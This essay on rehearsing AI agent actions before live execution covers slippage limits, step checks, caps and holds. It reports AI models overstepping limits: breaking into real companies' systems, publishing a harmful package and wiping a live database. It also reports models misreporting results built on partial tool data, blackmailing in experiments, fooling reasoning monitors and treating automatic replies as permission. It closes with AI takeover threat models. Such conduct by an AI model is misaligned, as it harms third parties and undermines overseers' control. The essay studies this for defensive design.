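Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 300,000 of a dollar-based currency. In Uniswap's older design, and leaving out fees, the product of the two amounts stays constant. Selling d ether to a pool with x ether and y dollars therefore yields

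y × d / (x + d).

If an agent simulates selling 1 ether to a pool that holds 100 ether and $300,000, the result is 300,000 / 101, or about $2,970. If somebody else sells 5 ether before the real sale, the pool then holds 105 ether and about $285,714, and the agent receives only about $2,695.

To prevent this, the agent sends a minimum payout with the trade. With a 1% tolerance, the minimum is $2,941, so the exchange cancels the trade that would pay $2,695. If the other person had sold only 0.3 ether, the agent would have received $2,953 and the trade would have gone through. According to Uniswap's documentation, applications typically also add a deadline, after which a waiting trade can't run.

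Unlike a version check, the minimum allows any change that leaves the result acceptable. This suits a busy exchange, where a rule against all changes would block almost every trade. Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) describes the tolerance as a balance between protection from price changes and a reliable trade. A wide tolerance lets the agent sell at a bad price, and a narrow one makes more trades fail.

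The limit also has to hold when the agent retries. If the agent simulates again after each cancellation and sets a new minimum 1% below the new price, it accepts the fall that the old limit rejected. The user's instructions should therefore set a minimum price that no later rehearsal can change.

Even a perfect simulation of a trade gives little protection against a later price change if the real trade doesn't set a minimum amount to receive. The security firm Zellic found code without this minimum when it audited the blockchain project ZetaChain. Zellic's *No slippage limit set in Uniswap swap* rates the problem as medium in severity and likelihood.

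### Comparing each real step with its prediction

A plan with several steps needs a check after each one, because an unexpected result in one step can invalidate the steps after it. The harness records what the rehearsal predicted for each step and compares it with the real result. If they differ in a way that matters, the harness stops, reads the live system's state again, and rehearses the remaining steps from that state.

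In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot planner attaches expected outcomes to each movement, for example that two glued blocks will rise together, and stops the sequence if the blocks come apart. It may then revise the plan, gather more information or correct its simulator. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) describes a monitor that also watches during a movement and interrupts it when a relevant object appears or disappears.

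Stopping at every difference would be impractical, since a new record always has a new number and a new time. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) leaves the choice to the designer, who lists the effects that matter for each action. The planner fills in their expected values, and a monitor compares only those. In the account clean-up, the comparison could look like this:

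| Step | Prediction | Live result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the accounts | 1,200 rows | 1,200 rows, with a different archive number | Continue |
| Delete the accounts | 1,200 deleted | 1,198 deleted, because two customers logged in | Remove the two from all later steps, then continue |
| Refund the first ten balances | Ten accepted | Nine accepted, one time-out | Look up the tenth refund before retrying |
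| Refund the next ten | Ten accepted | All rejected, because the accounts are closed | Stop |

If the later steps still use the original list despite the two logins, the company refunds two active customers and emails them that their accounts are gone. A mismatch matters if a later step depends on the value, if the action affected something that nobody approved, or if nothing in the rehearsal explains it.

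The right response also depends on the cause. The logins changed the live system after a correct rehearsal, so the agent only needs to read the accounts again. The provider rejected the refunds under a rule that the rehearsal lacked, so somebody has to correct the simulator or the plan before the agent rehearses again.

Some mismatches are only delays. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes an error in which Terraform creates an object and then can't find it. This often happens because the cloud service needs time to make the change visible everywhere. An agent should wait and read again, because if it concluded that the object didn't exist, it might create a second one.

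The comparison happens after the step, so it can't prevent the first mistake. A small first batch, like the ten refunds, limits the damage from that mistake.

### What agents do when a response is unexpected

An agent could in principle make these comparisons itself. How well it does so depends largely on whether the tool reports an error. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave nine models 400 tasks with simulated tools and made some tools fail. Some returned an open error, such as "not found". Others returned a valid-looking response with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. The fault affected either the first call only or every call to that tool. These are the percentages of tasks that two of the models completed:

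| Model | Prompt | Open error, first call | Open error, every call | Wrong content, first call | Wrong content, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Warns of failures | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Warns of failures | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

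Without failures, the two models completed 77% and 71% of the tasks. When only the first call returned wrong content, a single retry would have solved the problem, but the agents rarely noticed the error. The warning helped a lot, but real failures seldom come with one. Even with the warning, the recovery rate across all nine models was 37 points lower for wrong content than for open errors.

Some agents also present the wrong content as fact. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks that used real files and databases and included an injected fault. The agents gave a correct answer in 46% of runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 17%.

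Outcomes depended heavily on the type of fault. When the system denied permission, 78% of runs ended in an honest failure, but when a tool returned only part of the data, 38% ended in a false answer. In one case, an agent that had received half the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents seldom retry after receiving partial data because the call appears to have succeeded.

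Agents also struggle when the tools work but the situation changes during the task. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, built 227 such tasks. In one example, flight prices change while the agent is buying the cheapest ticket. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 35%. Hui and colleagues found three recurring mistakes in the failed runs:

- Agents continued with the old plan, often repeating the same call with similar arguments.
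- They noticed a problem but misread its cause, for example by treating a regulatory restriction as a technical fault.
- They adapted the plan but didn't check whether the new result met the goal.

Some of these tasks were impossible by design, and the right response was to tell the user so. Hui and colleagues improved a small model from 11% to 25% by training it on examples without these mistakes, so training can reduce the problem. Models newer than those in the three studies may also do better.

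An agent may notice something and still not act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would find them. In one set of tasks, agents saw a description of a command that returns the solution in over 90% of attempts, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, so the result probably overstates how often agents ignore useful surprises.

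### Turning a silent mismatch into an open error

Agents handle explicit errors better than plausible wrong data, so a program should compare conditions in the rehearsal with those in the real run and report any mismatch as an error. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that partly works this way. A second model watches for problems during the task, while code checks that the figures in the final answer appear in the tool results and recalculates totals. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut the share of false ones from 17% to 11%.

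However, recalculating a total can't reveal missing rows, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that arrived. The program needs to check the data against an independent figure, such as a row count recorded during the rehearsal.

The wording of the error matters too. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor added a note to each faulty result, with a description of the fault and the tools that could help. This raised success on Zhu and colleagues' tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Woo and colleagues' own error notes contain instructions to retry, correct the call or stop. These notes improved results on errors that the tool reported, but had no measurable effect on a test that also included silently corrupted data, probably because the system only recognises reported failures.

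Their note to the agent after a temporary failure is that retrying the same call should succeed. After a refund times out, retrying is safe only if the request carries an idempotency key. Otherwise, the harness should block the retry and tell the agent to look up the refund.

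## When the agent mistakes the real system for a rehearsal, or the reverse

Comparing a rehearsal with the real run helps only if the agent knows which one it is in. An agent that mistakes the live system for a test acts too freely. In the account clean-up, it might assume it is working in the staging database, run the deletion to see what happens, and delete 9,300 real accounts.

The other problem can arise even when the agent correctly recognises a test. It may behave differently there than it would in the live system, so its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it will do later.

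### A live database in the place of a test one

In late July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the design on its own. The model wiped everything within ten minutes, according to the developer's Reddit post, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's design. To plan a change, Prisma can replay the project's earlier changes in a disposable *shadow database*. According to the company of the same name, the tool wipes this database at the start of every run without asking. The agent ran the planning command but entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database.

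Prisma therefore emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two tables disappeared because the list didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

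Antipov says the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The known facts also fit the possibility that the agent knew the database was live but did not know the command would wipe it. A clear label on the database would help only with the first mistake. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging.

Prisma's documentation already warned against using the same address for both databases. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that Prisma 8 removes the shadow database and the reset command. With other tools, a harness could refuse to run a command that treats a live database as disposable. It should identify the database by something stored inside it, because one database can have several addresses. The simplest protection would have been to give the agent a separate test database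 and no password for the live one.

### Three break-ins during a supposed simulation

The developer's case does not show what the agent had concluded about its environment. Anthropic has complete transcripts of several similar mistakes, including the models' written reasoning.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs affected the same organisation. The two organisations that it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

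All six runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests, the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic also hadn't told the models where they were allowed to look for the flag.

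| Model | Sign that the target was real | How the model reasoned | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A working website with real users' data, whose owner had the same name as the fictional target | It recognised the system as real in all four runs, and in two it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry with genuine security certificates | It wrote that publishing a harmful package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated | Published the package, which 15 real systems installed |
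| Internal research model | A machine in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | It treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that this one was real | Stopped |

Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models responding better. It added that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and that the company would need more tests to be confident. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them ran only once.

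### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, because the models had a false but arguably reasonable belief about their environment. In September, it partly withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment, saying the explanation had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed and which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

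The assessment identifies two faults, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

To test for bias, the researchers showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way for only about 1% of its actions. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the original model had been told that it had no internet access and the copies had not. But the original model's explanations were poor. It thought the certificates were fake because it didn't recognise the organisations that issued them, and it treated the year 2026 on the computer's clock as proof that the scene was staged. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it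 called them scripted actors in the exercise. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

The bias also grew during the run. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, the share had dropped to about 15%, although the evidence had not weakened.

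The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, so its doubts were a poor safeguard here.

In one replayed exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% and continued. Under the cost rule for asking a person, even a 2% chance is far too high to proceed without asking if an attack on a real company could cause €100,000 of damage. Across many such exchanges, the model became certain that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

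The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first appeared, because when the researchers replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued much longer.

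Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Asked at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. They also added information to the transcript and measured how often the model still acted on the real website:

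| Added information | Replays in which the model acted on the website |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | about 67% |
| A notice from the website that access was not permitted | about 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that. Being told that it lacked permission did.

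These results have limits. Anthropic was studying its own models, and it used language models to classify most of the answers. The replays also start from transcripts in which the model had already taken questionable steps, which could make further ones more likely. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents. The report on Anthropic that METR published in November 2026 was a separate piece of work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

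This error can have causes other than a false statement in the prompt. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 case in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to AISI figures quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) notes that these agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they weren't.

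### GPT-6 Astra called the same target real and simulated

After its own incident, the institute tested how often models do this. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, placed OpenAI's models in difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with another language model writing the tools' responses, so no action could reach a real system. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

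GPT-6 Astra tried to insert harmful code into an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model got that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Astra often wrote about whether its surroundings were real. Within one run, it would call the same target real at some points and simulated at others, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called likely to be real. It often wrote that it should treat the effects as real despite its doubts, but it didn't consistently refrain from attacking afterward.

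Some of Astra's evidence was wrong. It concluded that a file's fingerprint (a string of characters computed from the file's contents) was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the researchers counted 64. In other cases Astra found real errors in the simulation, such as a bug in a puzzle meant to keep out automated users.

Astra also misread its instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, it asked for permission in 82% of runs. The harness always sent the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automatic.

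These results are harder to interpret because Astra was correct when it wrote that its targets were simulated, and it might be more careful with real ones. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of its behaviour, but they can't say how much. They also note that Astra exceeded the limits of the exercise either way. For a rehearsal, the more worrying finding is that the model's written view of its situation changed too often for anyone to predict its next action from it.

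### When the agent recognises the rehearsal

A small calculation shows how recognising a test can distort its result. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action with probability b when it judges that it is in a test, and with probability a when it judges that the system is real. It judges "test" with probability t during the rehearsal and t′ in the live system. The rate of harmful actions is then

tb + (1 − t)a in the rehearsal, and t′b + (1 − t′)a in the live system.

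Subtracting one from the other gives (t − t′)(b − a). The rehearsal is misleading if the agent can tell the two apart and also behaves differently in them. Here are two invented agents that judge "test" 90% of the time in the rehearsal and 10% of the time in the live system:

| Agent | Harm rate when it judges "test" | Harm rate when it judges "real" | Rate in the rehearsal | Rate in the live system |
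|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful in tests | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 18.2% |
| Careless in tests | 30% | 0% | 27% | 3% |

The first agent passes rehearsals it should fail. The second looks worse in rehearsal than it is, but it still does harm in the live system because it mistakes that system for a test 10% of the time.

Researchers have seen agents mistake the real system for a rehearsal, and the reverse. In June 2025, Anthropic reported on experiments set in a fictional company where Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an employee. The model chose blackmail more often when it wrote that the scenario was real than when it wrote that it was a test. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since.

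The newer measurements show the opposite pattern. For its September assessment, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did this only after writing that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 described everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but called the people in them bots or actors.

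This doesn't prove that the newer models are safe whenever a system is real. They correctly judged that the exercise was simulated, and another model was trying to provoke them, so Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates. Writing "this is a simulation" may also be an excuse for the action rather than its cause. If a model is careful only when it thinks a system is real, its safety depends on judging that correctly, which Mythos 5 and the research model failed to do.

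Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments and suggests that this may incline them to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. The model was right, but the same reasoning would be dangerous in a real system.

Test awareness becomes a problem when the agent works through a task in a copy and then makes its decisions again in the live system. It doesn't affect the rehearsal of a fixed action. For example, a deletion query removes the same rows whatever the agent thinks of its surroundings. For short tasks, the harness can avoid the problem by recording the exact actions from the rehearsal and running only those. In a long task with changing conditions, the agent has to make new decisions, so the rehearsal partly tests the agent's behavior, which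 test awareness can change.

Making the copy more realistic reduces the difference between t and t′, but this is hard. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator extra tools for details it often got wrong, such as file fingerprints, and had it regenerate responses in which the tested model noticed a mistake, but Astra still found errors.

### Truthful labels

The obvious remedy for the Anthropic incidents is to tell the agent the truth about its environment, and Anthropic's replays support this if the label is unambiguous and in the right place. Hints such as genuine certificates had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's response stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

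Labels also become less effective as the agent takes more turns. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A company should therefore have the harness add the label to every response from a tool that can change something, instead of stating it once at the start. The harness has to get the label from the connection itself, because a person who writes "staging" in the prompt can be wrong, as Anthropic was.

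But truthful labels make the second problem worse. They push t towards 1 and t′ towards 0, so the agent always knows when it is in a rehearsal. That protects against an agent that is careless in tests, but an agent that is careful only in tests would then do harm in 2% of rehearsals and 20% of live runs. Labels therefore suit rehearsals that check an action, but to learn how the agent behaves, the company needs a copy of the system that the agent can't easily recognise as a copy.

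Telling the agent what it may do avoids part of this dilemma, because the same limits can apply in a rehearsal and on the real system. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to Astra's instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that provoked the most attacks, the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but 8% is still too high for an action that nobody can undo. According to Out-Law, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents in its July incident what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

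### Enforced isolation

Isolation works whatever the agent concludes about its environment. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

It is hard to know whether the isolation is in place. Anthropic and Irregular both thought it was, and nobody noticed the first incident for about six months. Monitoring while the agent works would have helped. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen calls the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Isolation can also fail against a capable agent, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown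 flaw.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. A gate in front of irreversible actions should likewise check the address, the credentials and the effect seen in rehearsal, and ignore the agent's opinion about whether the system is real.

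Isolation doesn't help once the agent has to work in the live system, where all the company can do is limit what the agent's credentials allow.

### Treating every environment as real

The third remedy is to instruct the agent to behave as if every system were real. If the agent always obeyed, a and b would be equal, and the rehearsal would predict its live behaviour even if it could easily recognise the copy.

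The evidence suggests that the rule to treat the system as real is too weak to rely on. Astra wrote the rule down for itself and then broke it. Opus 4.7 accepted without such a rule that the website was real, but attacked it anyway because it assumed it had permission. The rule should therefore be that agents treat the system as real and don't assume that being able to reach it means being allowed to use it.

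Taken literally, the rule also defeats the purpose of a copy. An agent that treats the copied storage volume as real will refuse to delete it, or will ask a person first, and the company never learns that the billing job needs the volume. A more practical version has the agent treat systems as real by default and lets it act freely only where the harness has confirmed that the system is isolated, for instance by checking that the live system rejects the agent's credentials. If the confirmation is missing or contradicts what the agent observes, the agent stops and reports the problem.

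For that to work, the agent needs a way to stop. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times and also looked for other ways to finish, which led it into another organisation's system. The researchers later replayed the research model's run with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

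If an agent asks for permission when nobody is there to answer, the harness should also reply that nobody has approved the action. An automatic "proceed using your best judgement" can lead to the misreading that Souly and colleagues saw in Astra.

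## Actions that cannot be rehearsed

Some actions have effects that no copy, preview or test account can show. In the account clean-up, a rehearsal cannot show how 1,200 former customers will react to an email or whether the payment provider will accept refunds to their real cards.

### What stands in the way

| Obstacle | Example | What the agent can still check |
|---|---|---|
| The effect happens in other people's minds or systems | An email, a publication or a leaked secret | The recipients, the wording and the attachments |
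| The system is unique or too large to copy | The spam filters of the big mail providers, which may reject 1,200 similar messages from an address that normally sends ten a day | Delivery of single messages to the company's own accounts with those providers |
| The rehearsal would cause the effect | Asking customers whether they would mind losing their accounts, which tells them about the plan | A smaller version of the action, if the harm shrinks with it |
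| The outcome depends on a condition that holds only in the real event | The payment provider's fraud check, which may react to a sudden burst of real refunds | The provider's published limits |

Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. After a leak, a company can make an exposed password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a customer's medical history.

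A rehearsal that causes the effect may still be worth running on a small scale. For example, refunding one cent shows whether a card accepts refunds. This doesn't work if the harm is all-or-nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), mentions the Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Hans Bethe had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but only the explosion itself could fully test his calculation.

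### Holds and delays

When an agent books a €300 hotel room, the hotel may at first only *authorise* the card payment. The customer's bank sets the €300 aside, and the hotel later collects it by *capturing* the payment, or releases it. If the agent has booked the wrong week and the hotel allows cancellation, someone can cancel before the capture and no money moves. The authorisation is also a partial rehearsal, because it shows that the card works and the bank approves the payment. If the hotel never captures the payment, the hold eventually expires and the customer isn't charged. However, the customer can't spend the €300 while it is on hold.

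The payment provider pays out refunds at once, but the company can create its own hold by storing each refund as a pending entry and sending the request two days later. Emails can wait in the outbox in the same way. Many mail programs offer "undo send" by waiting a few seconds before sending the message.

A delay helps only if something happens during it that could expose the mistake. If 9,300 emails are held for a day and nobody looks at them, they still go out with the same mistake. The company should therefore plan checks for that period. For example, a program can compare the number of messages with the expected 1,200 and remove customers who have logged in since, while a person reads ten messages chosen at random. Delays are a bad idea for urgent messages, such as a warning about a stolen password.

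### A small first batch

The agent can also send a few of the emails and wait for the response before it sends the rest. Suppose it sends 50 of the 1,200 first. If a share p of the list is wrong, and everyone who wrongly receives an email complains, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

If 5% of the list is wrong, the chance of at least one wrong entry among 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If 0.5% is wrong, the chance is about 22%. Many people ignore such emails, so the chance of a complaint is lower. The table assumes that the agent stops for good after any complaint and otherwise sends the remaining 1,150 emails at once.

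| Share of the list that is wrong | Wrong recipients who complain | Chance that the first batch reveals the mistake | Wrong emails without a first batch | Wrong emails with one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 92% | 60 | 7 |
| 5% | One in five | 39% | 60 | 37 |
| 0.5% | All | 22% | 6 | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | One in five | 5% | 6 | 5.7 |

A first batch is good at catching common mistakes and poor at catching rare ones. If 0.5% of the list is wrong, that is six people, and a random batch would need about 470 emails, nearly 40% of the list, for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. (The formula above gives a higher number, because it is accurate only for batches that are small compared with the list.)

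The agent should choose the 50 customers at random. The first 50 by account number may all come from the company's own sign-ups, while the mistakes are among the accounts imported from the older system. The agent also has to wait long enough for people to read the email and answer.

Before the first email goes out, the company should write a stopping rule that specifies which complaints count. Some customers will object even though the company was right to close their account. If 2% do, a batch of 50 has about a 64% chance of producing at least one complaint, so a rule that stops at any complaint would usually stop a correct job. A better trigger is a complaint that contradicts the reason for the deletion, such as "I used my account last month." The harness should keep the remaining emails locked until the waiting time has passed, so that the agent can't dismiss a complaint and keep sending.

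### Caps and reversible alternatives

A cap limits the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. In the faulty clean-up, 7,600 customers have a credit balance averaging €40, so refunding them all would cost €304,000. If the harness allows refunds of at most €5,000 a day and someone notices the mistake on the third day, the company has paid out no more than €15,000. The cap also slows correct refunds, so €40,000 of them would take eight days.

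The cap has to cover the whole job, because an agent can stay below a limit on single refunds and still make thousands of them. A cap on the total number also works as an alarm. If the company expects 1,200 deletions and sets the limit at 1,500, the harness stops the faulty query even if nobody understands what is wrong with it.

When one message can do all the harm, as with a leaked secret, a limit on destinations works better than a cap on amounts. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their guard would have asked a person about that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would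 have done so in 18. The guard would have asked about the other 11 only because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak, which makes sense because a web address can itself carry data. The agents never ran with the guard, so the replay doesn't show how they would have reacted to it.

Often the best option is to replace the irreversible action with a reversible one. The company can deactivate the accounts for 90 days instead of deleting them. The email can then read "We will close your account on 1 March unless you log in" instead of "We have deleted your account". A customer listed by mistake can correct the error by logging in, without having to complain. The email still cannot be recalled, but a wrong one does much less harm. The company can also leave the credit balances in place until the accounts close, so that no refund goes out before customers have had a chance to respond.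 The disadvantages are that the clean-up takes three months longer and the company keeps personal data that it may have a duty to delete.

### Approval, or not acting

A person who approves an email can't rehearse it either, but may know that a customer is in the middle of a lawsuit, or that the company promised last year never to close accounts without a phone call. Approval also takes attention. In 1,209 harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, their guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, for more than one in five tool calls. People who answer that many requests are likely to stop reading them, which is a reason to use holds and caps for smaller actions and save approval for those that can do serious harm immediately.

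If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent has to compare acting with doing nothing. Let B be the benefit if the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and p the chance that it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

Suppose a settlement offer would save the company €5,000 in legal fees if its terms are right and cost €100,000 if they are wrong, and one in ten of the agent's plans is wrong. Sending the offer without a rehearsal would lose €5,500 on average. If the agent could rehearse the offer, and a pass lowered the chance of error to 1.5% as in the earlier calculation with Gecko's judge, sending it would gain about €3,400 on average. The agent can therefore have enough reason not to act just because it can't rehearse, even when nothing about the offer looks wrong.

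Doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if a settlement deadline passes. The agent should report that it didn't act, and why, early enough for a person to take over.

### The argument about a first critical try

Batches, delays and caps only help if people survive the first mistake and can correct it. Some AI researchers argue that deploying a highly capable AI system won't allow this. In their view, the outcome depends on how the system behaves when it has a real opportunity to do serious harm, and no safe test can include such an opportunity.

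Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which his research institute, MIRI, now publishes in an edited form. It concerns *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. In outline, it goes like this:

1. At some level of ability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone.
2. Developers therefore have to do their training and testing below that level, where a misaligned system poses no such threat.
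3. Above that level, the AI has new options and may also reason differently, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions in which nobody has tested it.
4. If it doesn't carry over, nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky calls the first time a system operates above the dangerous level the "first critical try". He accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, and he thinks people would find a solution within a hundred years if they could retry without limit. But he claims that they can't, and that the decisive problems may not appear early enough.

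Developers could try to provoke those problems in weaker systems. Yudkowsky says this helps to the extent that they predict every problem that will appear later, produce each one in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work in the stronger system. He doubts that they can do all of this. He also expects some problems to appear first under dangerous conditions, such as when an AI sees a real chance to kill and replace its programmers.

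Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difficulty in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Suppose you test whether your colleague Bob would be a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave perfectly, but the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, and he has no army to intimidate parliament with, so he never faces the temptation that a real dictator would.

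Yudkowsky and Soares argue that staging a convincing opportunity to misbehave tests the wrong system, because an AI that falls for a fake opportunity is weaker than one that can recognise a real one. Even if the weaker AI believes the opportunity is real and behaves well, the developers still need a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they can't check that theory in advance.

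### What Carlsmith separates

Carlsmith points out that a critical try isn't alarming in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the water is poisoned, since the drinker wouldn't get to learn from a mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The danger of an AI system likewise depends on how likely it is to be misaligned, and being unable to repeat the test isn't evidence either way.

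Carlsmith distinguishes having to succeed the first time from being unable to learn beforehand. The moon landing had to work the first time, and it did, because engineers had learned enough in similar situations where less was at stake. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that this method won't work for it, and he thinks this claim needs its own argument. One possible reason he finds particularly important is that AI systems might actively work against attempts to discover their motives.

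Carlsmith then asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He describes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity:

- One AI could do it alone.
- Several AIs could do it by coordinating.
- Several AIs could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- Several AIs could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power over a long period.

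He thinks people can avoid the first situation, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. This is a cap on a much larger scale, since it limits what one system could do instead of relying on how it chooses to behave. Coordination between AIs is harder to rule out because people may need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs, and the restraining systems could join in. Uncoordinated power-seeking over a short period is harder still to rule out, since cutting the systems off from each other doesn't prevent it. Over a long period, people have more time to notice and stop each attempt.

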